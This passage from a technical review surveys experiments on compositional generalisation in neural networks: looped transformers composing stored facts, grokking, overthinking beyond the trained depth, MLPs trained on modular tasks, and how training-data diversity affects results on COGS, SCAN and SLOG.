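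Zhao and colleagues retrained seven modifications at 3 billion parameters, all of which had scored above the baseline at the smaller size. All seven beat the baseline again, a less negative result than the paper's title suggests, although each had only one run. Their ranking changed considerably, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The small-scale results were therefore a better guide to whether a modification helped than to how much it helped.

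The study gives only indirect evidence about composition. Its benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading and common sense, and none tests combinations deliberately held out of training. A modification could therefore improve composition without raising these scores, or raise them for unrelated reasons. The study also didn't test Compositional Attention, copying decoders or shared layers, and every model used rotary position encodings.

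Ordinary validation was misleading here too. Replacing softmax with a function that scores each token separately increased validation loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy from 48.3% to 32.2%.

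## Experiments on applying the same layers repeatedly

Csordás and colleagues got some of their gains on PCFG SET by giving every layer the same weights. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, builds on this idea by applying one block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Four layers looped twice do as much computation as eight ordinary layers, with half as many layer weights. The number of loops can also change after training, so the same model can do more computation on harder inputs.

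### The two-hop task

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a direct model has to find that the performer is John Lennon and then that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the "bridge entity" that links the two facts. The model learned these facts in training and stores them in its weights, whereas in the similar earlier question about the profession of John's mother, the prompt listed the facts.

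An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it matters where it stores a fact. Suppose an eight-layer model has to identify Lennon and then his spouse, and stores both facts in its first four layers. If it has identified Lennon by layer 4, the later layers then need the fact about his spouse, but they can't use the earlier layers' weights. The model fails unless training has also put a copy of that fact in the later layers.

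*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented facts. The main dataset had 200 relations and 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training set contained every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of them. The other 5% are called "unused facts" below. One test used new two-hop questions about the 95%, and a harder one used questions that combined two unused facts.

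After about 14,000 steps, an eight-layer transformer answered over 99% of the training questions correctly, but no more than 9.2% of new questions about familiar facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on the new questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had described it in *Grokking*, which studied networks trained on small algorithmic datasets. Wang and colleagues' transformer, however, still scored zero on questions about unused facts after 2 million steps.

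To find out why, Wang and colleagues used the "logit lens", which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which token it would predict. They also replaced intermediate vectors with those from slightly different questions and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the first five layers found the bridge entity and the later ones looked up the second fact.

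They explain grokking by how much each solution has to store. In one run, training included 273,600 two-hop questions. Memorising their answers and the 40,000 facts means storing 313,600 items, whereas storing every fact twice takes only 80,000. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the smaller solution, and increasing the penalty made grokking happen sooner. But training pushes the later layers to store a copy of a fact only if some training question uses it as the second hop, so they never acquire the unused facts.

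Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, an ordinary transformer had to compare two entities, for instance by age. It could look up both ages at once in the same early layers, and it did generalise to unused facts. In the other, Wang and colleagues returned to the two-hop task and gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The model then began to answer questions about unused facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than for familiar ones.

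### Four layers, looped

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested looping on a dataset of the same size, again excluding 5% of the facts from all training compositions. They trained a four-layer block with one, two, four or eight loops and compared it with an ordinary eight-layer transformer.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Layers applied | Questions about unused facts |
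|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, one pass | 4 | 4 | Fails |
| Eight ordinary layers | 8 | 8 | Fails |
| Four layers, two loops | 4 | 8 | Generalises, levelling off after about 7,000 passes through the data |
| Four layers, four loops | 4 | 16 | Generalises after about 2,000 passes |
| Four layers, eight loops | 4 | 32 | Generalises |

The most informative comparison is between a model with eight ordinary layers and one with four layers looped twice. Both apply eight layers and use the same kind of attention, but the ordinary model failed and the looped model succeeded because it reused its weights, even though this left it with fewer parameters. The four-loop model also learned in fewer hours than the two-loop model, despite doing more computation on each pass through the data.

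The four-loop model learned in three stages. It first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about familiar facts, and generalised to unused facts only after it had nearly perfected those. Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens to examine a two-loop model at each stage. At first it predicted the answer with no sign of the bridge entity, which suggests memorisation. Later the bridge appeared and the right answer followed in deeper layers, but only for familiar facts. In the last stage, this also happened for unused facts. The ordinary eight-layer model could also find the bridge for unused facts, but it never completed the second hop.

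To check whether the model used the bridge, the researchers corrupted the first part of a question, restored one intermediate vector, and measured how much this recovered the correct answer. In the looped model, restoring the vector at any layer of the first loop helped. In the ordinary model, the bridge for unused facts appeared only around layer 7, too late for a second lookup. Schug and colleagues did not run a causal test like this on their latent code.

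### A fact can be available but unusable

The entities in Kohli and colleagues' test could still be familiar from training compositions, which is an important limitation. Each entity had 20 facts and 5% of facts were unused, so an average entity had only one unused fact, and its other 19 could appear in training compositions.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed that overlap by using two separate sets of 500 entities with the same 50 relations. The training data included all 5,000 facts about each set, but its 10,000 two-hop questions were only about the first. An ordinary looped transformer with two loops correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set and only 8.3% of those about the second. Separating the entities may not explain the whole drop, because the training data also had only 2 two-hop questions per fact in the first set, compared with about 7 in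 Kohli and colleagues' experiment.

After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both sets. The first hop had worked, and the second loop used a block that could recall every fact. However, the vector for the bridge had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the entity's ordinary token vector in the first set, and 0.27 in the second. The block had learned single facts starting from ordinary token vectors, so its input in the second loop was different from the input it had learned with.

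Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the model. Between the loops, they mixed the bridge's vector with the token vector of the entity that the logit lens predicted. Giving the token vector a weight of 10% raised accuracy on the second set from 8.3% to 25.9%. At a weight of about 50%, accuracy on both sets approached 100%.

The result fits the condition in Li's theorem. Looping ensures that the component handling the second hop has learned every fact, but that component must also receive the bridge in a form that appeared in training. Fu and colleagues' own architecture, DiscoLoop, adds a predicted token vector to the intermediate vector after each loop. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on both sets. On a version with simple English sentences such as "Finley's teacher is Anya", it scored about 95% on the second set, where the ordinary looped model still failed.

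Models can also make the second fact available without looping, by writing out the bridge entity first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports imperfect accuracy on unused facts with looping, and cites nearly 100% for models trained to write out the bridge entity.

### Adding new facts after grokking

A model that had learned a general rule for combining facts should be able to apply it to any fact it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with shared-layer transformers trained on a dataset the same size as Wang and colleagues'. They then taught the models 2,000 new facts about existing entities. They kept 8,000 of the old facts in the training data, along with two-hop questions based on them, so that the models would not forget how to compose.

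If the first hop used a new fact and the second an old one, a grokked model could complete the chain almost at once. If the second hop used a new fact, the model still found the right bridge entity but couldn't produce the answer without much more training, or many examples that used the new facts in compositions. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found could explain this, since a new fact learned on its own starts from an ordinary token vector. Either way, the model had learned something less general than a rule for following any two links.

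He and colleagues also question whether grokking matters. They added training questions that used each previously unused fact once as a first hop and once as a second hop, always with a familiar fact in the other position. The model then learned to combine these facts within 300,000 steps, whereas ordinary grokking took about a million. It reached its answers through the bridge entity in the same way and was no worse at using new facts. Long training therefore seems to compensate for missing examples without producing a better method.

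In another run, the extra questions used these facts only as second hops. Accuracy on new questions again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, which looked like grokking. But the model did not use the correct bridge entity, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of composition unless researchers also examine how the model gets its answers. He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding questions, so they can't say how common this false grokking is.

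### Chains longer than those in training

The two-hop experiments test systematicity. To test productivity, Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on longer chains of facts, then tested them on chains longer than any in training. They used 200 entities and 10 relations. Training began with single facts and two-hop questions. Once a model reached 95% on new two-hop questions, they added three-hop questions, and they continued adding one hop at a time until the model could no longer reach 95%.

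In an earlier version of this experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops also did well at 80. But when the researchers replaced internal vectors during a 60-hop question, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. For example, if everyone in a dataset works for one of three firms and all three are in London, "the city of the employer of ..." is London whatever comes before it. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, so that two different entities never lead to the same answer.

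On the corrected task, models trained with more loops generally learned longer chains. Running them for extra loops at test time let them handle even longer ones.

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain reached with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

When run with the same number of loops as in training, every model struggled on chains longer than those it had learned. Running extra loops helped only the models trained with more than four loops. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers also learned longer chains than a four-layer one, but shorter chains than looped models that used the same amount of computation. None of these ordinary transformers could handle chains longer than those in its training data.

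Kohli and colleagues also trained a model with the number of loops drawn at random between two and eight for each batch. It learned longer chains in training than the model with eight fixed loops, and it handled longer chains in testing. To find out why, they trained several models on the same chains of up to 12 hops. Both the varied model and the eight-loop model then reached 19 hops, while the six-loop model reached 14. Varying the number of loops therefore helped mainly by allowing the model to learn from longer chains.

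The pace of learning suggests that the varied model had found a reusable procedure. The model took more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, then learned up to 19 hops with very few further steps. A model that had learned 20 hops could reach over 90% on 21-hop questions after as few as 50 steps of training on those questions alone.

Running too many loops made answers worse. The lead of the correct answer over its closest competitor grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, leaving less room for error. This decline, known as overthinking, was slower in the model trained with varied numbers of loops. Beyond 15 loops, that model gained nothing on longer chains. Kohli and colleagues also tried stopping automatically once the model's predictions had settled and it was reasonably confident, which matched the number of loops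 to chain length.

These results depended on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues normally set certain weights to zero before training, so that at first each loop passed its input through unchanged. They also trained a five-loop model five times with standard random initial weights. One run did not improve with extra loops, one improved and stayed stable, and three improved to varying degrees but got worse with too many loops.

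### Why extra loops stop helping

According to *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), Bansal and colleagues showed in 2022 that overthinking also affects recurrent networks. They reduced the problem by feeding the input in again at every loop and by training the network to continue from partly finished computations. Kohli and colleagues report that feeding the input in again did not solve overthinking for chains of stored facts.

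Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, proved how the problem arises in a simplified model. The task is to decide which points in a network of links are connected, directly or through other points. With N points, the input is a matrix P that spreads each point's weight over itself and its neighbours. After t loops, the trained model's output is

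E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) (P^(3^t) − E),

where E is a matrix with 1/N in every entry. Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread. The learned number γ controls how much of that information remains.

If training uses too few loops for information to spread completely, the output contains errors. Training reduces the loss from these errors by making γ slightly less than 1, which moves the output towards E. The effect is small at the training depth but grows quickly beyond it. The table shows the effect when γ is 0.999.

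| Loops | Steps of spreading | Share of the network information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 98.7% |
| 6 | 729 | 69.5% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 33.5% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 3.8% |

Once almost all of this information is gone, every pair of points has nearly the same score, and the model predicts connections that don't exist. With too few loops, it misses real ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on chains of four points. It found every connection in chains of 16 points when it ran for six loops, but made mistakes with fewer or more.

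The theorem guarantees a range of safe loop counts, which widens when training uses more loops than the training examples need. For very long chains, the guarantee extends to nearly the square of the training length if training uses only as many loops as the chains require, and to nearly the fourth power if it uses one more. But training with more loops was harder. From one starting point, models with up to four loops trained successfully, while those with six or eight barely improved with the same amount of compute.

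The proof covers linear attention without a feed-forward network, trained on unlimited data from a special starting point. It shows one way a useful update can become harmful, but not that Kohli and colleagues' models fail for the same reason.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined the internals of models closer to those. They trained two kinds of looped transformer on chains of up to 11 facts. One followed Kohli and colleagues' design. The other fed the input in again at each loop and matched the number of loops to the length of the input.

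The two models learned different procedures. The model with repeated input kept the current entity at the position where the answer would appear and applied one relation to it per loop. In the model based on Kohli and colleagues' design, each relation's position received an entity from the position before it, so the result moved along the question. Liang and colleagues checked this by inserting the entity from another question at the fifth position of a 14-hop chain. In 73.4% of cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the inserted entity. The two designs differ in several other ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference produced the two procedures.

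In the model based on Kohli and colleagues' design, an entity's vector could also remain easy to read after the model could no longer use it. After some extra loops, the logit lens still identified one such entity 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next hop had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector, computed from the average difference between fresh and older states, raised the score to 0.698. Fu and colleagues also found that a bridge entity could be readable without being usable.

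On very long chains, these vectors deteriorated and the models rarely recovered from mistakes, so even a small error rate matters. If each hop has a 2% chance of failing, a model completes 20 hops correctly about 67% of the time, but 60 hops only 30% of the time. In the model with repeated input, much of the damage was in the vector that held the current entity. When Liang and colleagues replaced that vector in a 30-token question with one from a 20-token version, accuracy on the later hops rose from 5.5% to 83.6%.

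They also found that a model can handle longer chains without working out every step. In one task, the model had to repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and take the remainder after division by M. With M = 50, multiplying by 10 gives the same result for 3, 8 and 13, so the model doesn't always need the exact earlier value. The model with repeated input generalised to longer chains when M was 50, although most of the early intermediate values were hard to find inside it. Prime values of M rule out most such shortcuts, and of these the model generalised only for M = 11.

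### Decay and gated memory

One remedy for small errors that build up from loop to loop is to make them fade. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, studied this with Rule 30, a simple program that updates a row of 64 cells. Each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours, and a single wrong cell soon affects many others. They trained looped transformers to perform one update per loop for up to 12 loops, then ran them for 60 loops.

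The LSTM-UT model adds a separate memory with learned gates that control what is stored, forgotten and read at each loop. The experiments compared it with simpler changes to the looped model. An ordinary looped model computes x + Δ(x), where x is the vector carried between loops and Δ(x) is the block's update, and one of the simpler changes was to compute 0.9x + Δ(x) instead.

| Looped model | Rows exactly right after 60 updates | Loops needed to halve a small error |
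|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 39 |
| Input fed in again at each loop | 0% | 32 |
| Carried vector multiplied by 0.9 | 99.6% | 6 |
| LSTM-UT | 99.7% | 4 |
| Gated updates and multiplication by 0.9 | 41.3% | 7 |

Simply multiplying by 0.9 on each loop worked almost as well as the full gated memory. This leaves about 53% of an old error after six loops (0.9⁶), which is close to the measured halving time. Adding gates to this model made it unreliable, and only two of five runs succeeded.

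Gates were more useful for remembering earlier results. In a second task, models had to continue the updates and later reproduce an earlier row. Over 20 loops, the ordinary looped model recalled 53.8% of rows exactly, LSTM-UT 67.6%, and a model with gated updates but no separate memory 70.5%. Multiplying by 0.9 gave no improvement.

Kavuncu and Hafez also tested CoTFormer, a looped transformer whose attention can reach stored keys and values from every earlier loop. It failed within three updates of its trained depth. It did better when it could attend only to the most recent stored loop, so access to older loops made it harder to continue the computation. These experiments used Rule 30, which involves no stored facts, so they don't show that decay would extend Kohli and colleagues' chains.

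### Looped models trained on natural text

Kohli and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to large language models. In their experiments, each entity and relation was a single token, and every question had the same form. Natural text describes the same fact in many ways and often combines it with others, so researchers can rarely tell which facts a model has seen only in isolation. The weakness that looping fixes might therefore be less common in large models, or confined to rare facts.

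Looping also requires more computation, though this matters little in small experiments. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping a model N times multiplies its training computation by about N, and that using this computation for more parameters usually works better. They report that their own looped models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, beat ordinary transformers with the same training budget. However, they matched the budgets by training time, and estimate that the 20-billion-parameter model does about 1.4 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model.

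Gao and colleagues' models use only two loops, and they repeat each layer before moving to the next. In a 24-layer model, for example, layer 3 runs twice, then layer 4, and so on. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the whole block runs again, so a fact stored in an early layer is available after a later layer has found the bridge. Repeating each layer immediately doesn't allow this, so any advantage of Gao and colleagues' models must come from something other than what explains success on unused facts.

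Fu and colleagues also trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary looped model. The gain is small and may be unrelated to composition, because the benchmarks do not test combinations of facts held out from training.

Large looped models also differ in how they respond to extra loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with four loops, became less accurate at predicting the next token when it ran for six, falling from 60.5% to 58.0%. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over its loops, while two other models gained 2 to 4 points in the first few loops and then levelled off.

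## Experiments on the diversity, coverage and scale of training data

He and colleagues taught a model to combine previously unused facts by adding a few well-chosen training questions, without changing its architecture. Other researchers have varied training data much more systematically, changing how many combinations a training set contains, which combinations it contains, and how many kinds of each part it includes.

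### Networks without attention

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked whether a network without attention can generalise compositionally if it is large enough and is trained on enough tasks. They mostly used multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers like the feed-forward part of a transformer layer.

Their tasks resemble the ones on which Kobayashi and colleagues' ordinary transformers failed. Each task again mixes the weight matrices Θₘ of a few modules, chosen from a total of M. The task code z gives each module in use a weight between 0.5 and 1.0 and the others zero, so the correct output for an input x is

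y = Ω ReLU( z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + … + z_MΘ_Mx ),

where Ω is a fixed matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce y.

Choosing three of 16 modules gives 16 × 15 × 14 / 6 = 560 combinations. Tasks can also use one or two modules, which adds 16 and 120 combinations, for a total of 696. Each combination has many versions with different weights.

The networks generalised better when trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Holding out 99% of combinations leaves only five or six for training when there are 560 in total, but about 9,000 when there are 906,192, the number of ways to choose six modules from 32.

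Larger networks also generalised better, provided they had enough training tasks. This was not a foregone conclusion, since a larger network can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a theorem about the size of the general solution. A multilayer perceptron can compute every task in the family to within an error ε using a number of neurons proportional to

1/√ε + M,

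if the sizes of x, y and the hidden layer stay fixed. Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore at most doubles the bound, while the number of three-module combinations rises from 560 to 4,960. A network that memorised each combination separately would have to grow much faster.

The proof builds such a network. Its first layer adds up the modules in the proportions that z gives, which requires only a weighted sum. The network then has to multiply the result by x, and ReLU units can't multiply two inputs directly. It uses the identity

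ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4.

For example, 0.6 × 0.5 = (1.21 − 0.01) / 4 = 0.3. ReLU units can approximate a square with a chain of short straight lines. Doubling the number of lines cuts the error to a quarter, so the number needed for an error of ε grows as 1/√ε. The theorem proves that a compact solution exists, but not that training finds it.

### Different ways to describe the task

Redhardt and colleagues also varied how the network learned which task to perform. The "identity" encoding gives it z directly, and the "orthogonal" encoding gives it a fixed rotation of z. The "language" encoding is an instruction to use certain modules. Two others scramble z in reversible but nonlinear ways, and the "few-shot" encoding gives only example inputs and outputs for the task.

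The table shows results for 16 modules, with up to three per task. R² measures how well predictions match the true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The middle columns show how well a linear formula can recover z.

| Encoding | R² for z, from the encoding | R² for z, from the third hidden layer | R² on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
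| Orthogonal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Few-shot | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Every encoding worked, although some required larger networks. In the last three rows, no linear formula could reliably recover z from the original description, but one could after the network had transformed it. Across network sizes and amounts of data, better recovery of z was associated with better generalisation. Networks that failed to generalise could lose z in their deeper layers even when they had received it directly.

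The few-shot result is the most surprising, because Kobayashi and colleagues' ordinary transformers also learned tasks from examples but failed on new pairs of modules. Both task families mix the modules before a nonlinear step, so this mixing does not by itself prevent an ordinary network from generalising. The number of tasks may explain much of the difference, since Kobayashi and colleagues trained on only 12 pairs of modules. But the two studies also used different networks and input formats.

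### What attention adds

In an appendix, Redhardt and colleagues repeated the data experiment with a four-layer transformer that received z followed by x. The transformer also generalised as the number of distinct training tasks grew, and it needed fewer of them than the multilayer perceptron. Each network has about 3 million weights under the default settings, so size doesn't explain the advantage.

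Attention is therefore not necessary for compositional generalisation on these tasks, but it may reduce the data required. A plausible reason is that attention multiplies numbers computed from different inputs, while a multilayer perceptron has to approximate multiplication. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two networks also differ in depth and in how they receive the input. It also doesn't show that multilayer perceptrons could replace transformers on language, where inputs vary in length and the relevant words can be anywhere.

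### Compositional and connected support

Many training tasks are not enough if they are the wrong ones. An example from Schug and colleagues' study of modular solutions combines six modules in pairs. Each cell below is one of the 15 pairs.

| | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 | Module 5 | Module 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | train | | | | test |
| Module 2 | – | train | | | |
| Module 3 | – | – | link | | |
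| Module 4 | – | – | – | train | |
| Module 5 | – | – | – | – | train |

Training data has compositional support if every module appears in at least one training task. The four "train" pairs meet this condition, but removing the pair 1–2 would violate it, because module 1 appears in no other training pair.

Schug and colleagues call the linking condition that Kobayashi and colleagues tested "connected support". It requires that a chain of training tasks, each sharing a module with the next, connect all the modules. The four "train" pairs do not meet this condition, but they do with the pair 3–4 added.

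A small calculation shows how a learner can go wrong without the link. Suppose the correct task network has two hidden units, applies a ReLU to each and adds the results. For one input, module 1 contributes (4, −3) to the two units, module 4 contributes (−3, 4) and module 5 contributes (1, 2). A learner might store modules 4 to 6 with the two units swapped.

| Modules | Correct units and output | Units and output with the order swapped in modules 4 to 6 |
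|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | (−2, 6), output 6 | (6, −2), output 6 |
| 1 and 4 | (1, 1), output 2 | (8, −6), output 8 |

Training on modules 4 and 5 together can't reveal the mistake, because both versions output 6. The difference appears only when a task combines the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues point out that this problem affects every kind of learner, because two different sets of modules produce exactly the same training data. Neither attention nor a larger network can tell the two sets apart from that data.

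When both conditions are met, relatively few combinations can be enough. For the six modules, Schug and colleagues' theorem requires only the five connected pairs, provided the hypernetwork is the right size and fits them perfectly. For each pair, training needs three tasks with different weights, and unlimited examples of each task. The number of tasks grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

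In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments with 16 modules, violating either condition harmed generalisation. Networks did well when a few modules appeared in nearly all training tasks, but noticeably worse when some modules were rare, with most of these appearing in just one training task. Unequal frequencies alone did no harm, so the problem was too few examples of certain modules. If a rare module appears in only one task, a network can memorise that task without learning what the module does elsewhere.

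SCAN's "jump" split has a similar weakness, because no training example combines "jump" with any other word. In a comparable test, Schug and colleagues trained hypernetworks on tasks that each used a single module. The training covered every module, but the networks combined them poorly.

The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Schug and colleagues found that hypernetworks much larger than necessary generalised less well, perhaps because a network with spare modules can use a separate one for each training task. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger multilayer perceptrons generalised better. The architectures differ, and spare capacity is less useful for memorising tasks when there are many more of them.

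Each support condition is either met or not met. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* replaces both with a continuous measure, which the next section describes.

### More images or more combinations

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the number of training examples separately from the number of combinations. The networks had to identify two properties of an object in a picture, such as its colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k training combinations, so training covered n × k of the n² combinations.

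With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, for example, training includes eight of the 16 combinations. If each object can appear in 8 positions and 12 rotations, the training set has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 images. Adding positions makes the dataset larger, but it still contains only eight combinations of colour and shape.

Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training data covered more values and combinations, but not when it only added images of the same combinations. The main network was a ResNet-50, which has no attention, and replacing it with a vision transformer did not help.

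Uselis and colleagues explain the benefit by how the network represents combinations. With enough diversity, the vector for a red square becomes the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". A network with this structure can work out the vector for a blue circle from three other objects:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

They proved that once the vectors have this additive form, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. With less diverse training data, the networks learned features that identified the training combinations but did not combine additively.

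To give the networks favourable conditions, the researchers chose the best version of each by its accuracy on the test combinations, so the scores are optimistic. The large pretrained vision models they also tested, including CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly. Many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images.

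### Type diversity in COGS

Moisio and colleagues applied a similar idea to language. They define the type diversity of a grammatical category as the number of different constructors (words or grammar rules) that can build a member of it. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same noun-phrase rule, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Adding the noun "dog" therefore increases the type diversity of nouns but not of noun phrases.

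One proposed explanation for why transformers find structural generalisation harder than lexical generalisation is that the benchmarks contain many words but few structures. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: a simple noun, a name, and a noun with a modifier such as "on the plate".

Their first experiment re-examined a result from *ReCOGS*. Accuracy on subjects such as "the cake on the table" had risen from 0% to 24.7% when Wu and colleagues added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. They attributed the improvement to word order, because the new phrases showed the network that a long phrase can come before the verb.

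Moisio and colleagues tested this by removing the new phrases from object position and keeping them in subject position, where they would still show the relevant word order. Accuracy fell from 32.0% in their replication to 0.2%. They conclude that the network must be trained on both kinds of phrase as objects to learn that they belong to the same category. It can then infer that a phrase such as "the cake on the table" may also be a subject.

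They then made noun phrases more diverse step by step. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it, and the margin is the standard deviation over 12 runs. The test phrases never appear as subjects in training.

| Addition to the training data | Accuracy on subjects such as "the cake on the table" |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7 ± 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 ± 4.3% |
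| The same phrases as objects | 16.8 ± 8.5% |
| Adjectives | 26.0 ± 13.7% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 ± 18.2% |
| Plurals | 69.3 ± 12.7% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 ± 10.2% |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4 ± 1.9% |

The first row is a control for dataset size. Adding 60% more sentences of familiar kinds had no benefit. Verb tenses are a second control, because they make the language richer without adding new kinds of noun phrase. With them, accuracy rose by only four points, well within the variation between runs.

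This is strong evidence that the zero scores on this case were largely due to the dataset. A transformer can overcome the failure without architectural changes or examples of the held-out combination, although Kim and Linzen had attributed it to the architecture. The wide margins in the middle rows show that some runs reached a much more general solution than others with the same data.

### Words and structures compared on SCAN

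COGS has too few noun-phrase structures for an even comparison between lexical and structural generalisation. Moisio and colleagues therefore built 120 versions of SCAN that varied the diversity of three categories:

- verbs, with "jump" held out except as a one-word command
- verb phrases, with "opposite" held out except in "walk opposite right"
- larger commands that rearrange three phrases, with one rearrangement held out except for a single simple example.

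The experiments added up to 90 invented verbs, 90 invented verb-phrase patterns and 16 rearrangements. One invented word, "avaa", turns "walk avaa left" into LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. The training sets had roughly equal numbers of tokens, so a more diverse set had fewer examples of each constructor.

In all three categories, accuracy rose from about 0% to 3% with little diversity in the relevant category to between 60% and 90% with more. Patel and colleagues had found in 2022 that adding verbs to the training data brought transformers close to perfect accuracy on the "jump" split, where none of Ontañón and colleagues' changes to the architecture had improved accuracy. The new experiment shows a similar effect for structures.

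Diversity in one category can also help with another, but only up to a point. With 10 invented verbs, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 invented verbs, adding those patterns lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%, probably because the network received fewer examples of each verb.

Moisio and colleagues conclude that structural generalisation is not significantly harder for transformers when type diversity is equal. The SCAN results support this. However, each SCAN structure has its own signal word, such as "opposite" or "avaa", so learning one may be more like learning a word than a new noun phrase in COGS, where the modifier can begin with "in", "on" or "beside". On COGS, natural additions raised accuracy to 73%, still below the nearly perfect scores on many lexical cases.

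### SLOG and the remaining difficulties

SLOG, which Li and colleagues built in 2023, adds questions and relative clauses to COGS. Moisio and colleagues tested 13 of its 17 structural cases. They left out three that require variable names absent from training and one that transformers already solve almost perfectly. Their changes to the training data raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, and most of the gain came from more diverse noun phrases.

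Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% on one test of nested relative clauses, but only from 0% to 1.8% on subjects containing relative clauses, such as "the cat that slept".

Some improvements came from details of the output format. To answer "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the network has to put a question mark in the recipient's slot. The network produced more than one question mark in 63.2% of answers when the format listed the roles before the jacket, but in only 18.1% when the jacket came first.

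Adding verb tenses also helped with questions such as "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?" The logical form records each verb's tense, but if every verb is in the past, a network can do well in training without learning which tense belongs to which verb. In the best runs, mismatched variables were the only cause of 25.0% of errors on these questions without the extra tenses, and of none with them. Moisio and colleagues take this as a warning that simplifying a language can remove the clues that lead a network to learn a rule.

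### CFQ and compound divergence

Type diversity conflicts with an earlier measure of how difficult a compositional test is. Keysers and colleagues introduced that measure in 2020 with CFQ, the benchmark of questions and database queries. It compares the training and test sets on two scales, both from 0 to 1. Atom divergence is the difference in how often the two sets use the basic parts, and compound divergence is the difference in how often they use combinations of parts.

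Keysers and colleagues sought splits with low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so that the test set combines familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Accuracy on CFQ fell sharply as compound divergence rose. They concluded that compound divergence captures the main difficulty of compositional generalisation.

Moisio and colleagues found the opposite on the SCAN variants, where accuracy rose with compound divergence (average correlations were between 0.89 and 0.96 for the three categories). Accuracy also rose with atom divergence.

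The results conflict because the two groups increased divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues moved more combinations out of training, so the test required more generalisation. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and added invented words and structures to the training data. Most of these additions don't occur in the test, so they make the training and test sets less alike, but they also give the network more evidence about the category. The same divergence score can therefore describe either a harder test or a more informative training set, so Moisio and colleagues' result doesn't show that divergence itself helps.

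### Whether structural tests are fair

Researchers also disagree about whether a structural test is reasonable when its training data has too little diversity. If modified noun phrases appear only as objects in training, the data fits a rule that allows modifiers only on objects as well as it fits one that allows them on any noun phrase. A network can therefore learn the object-only rule without making any mistake on the training data.

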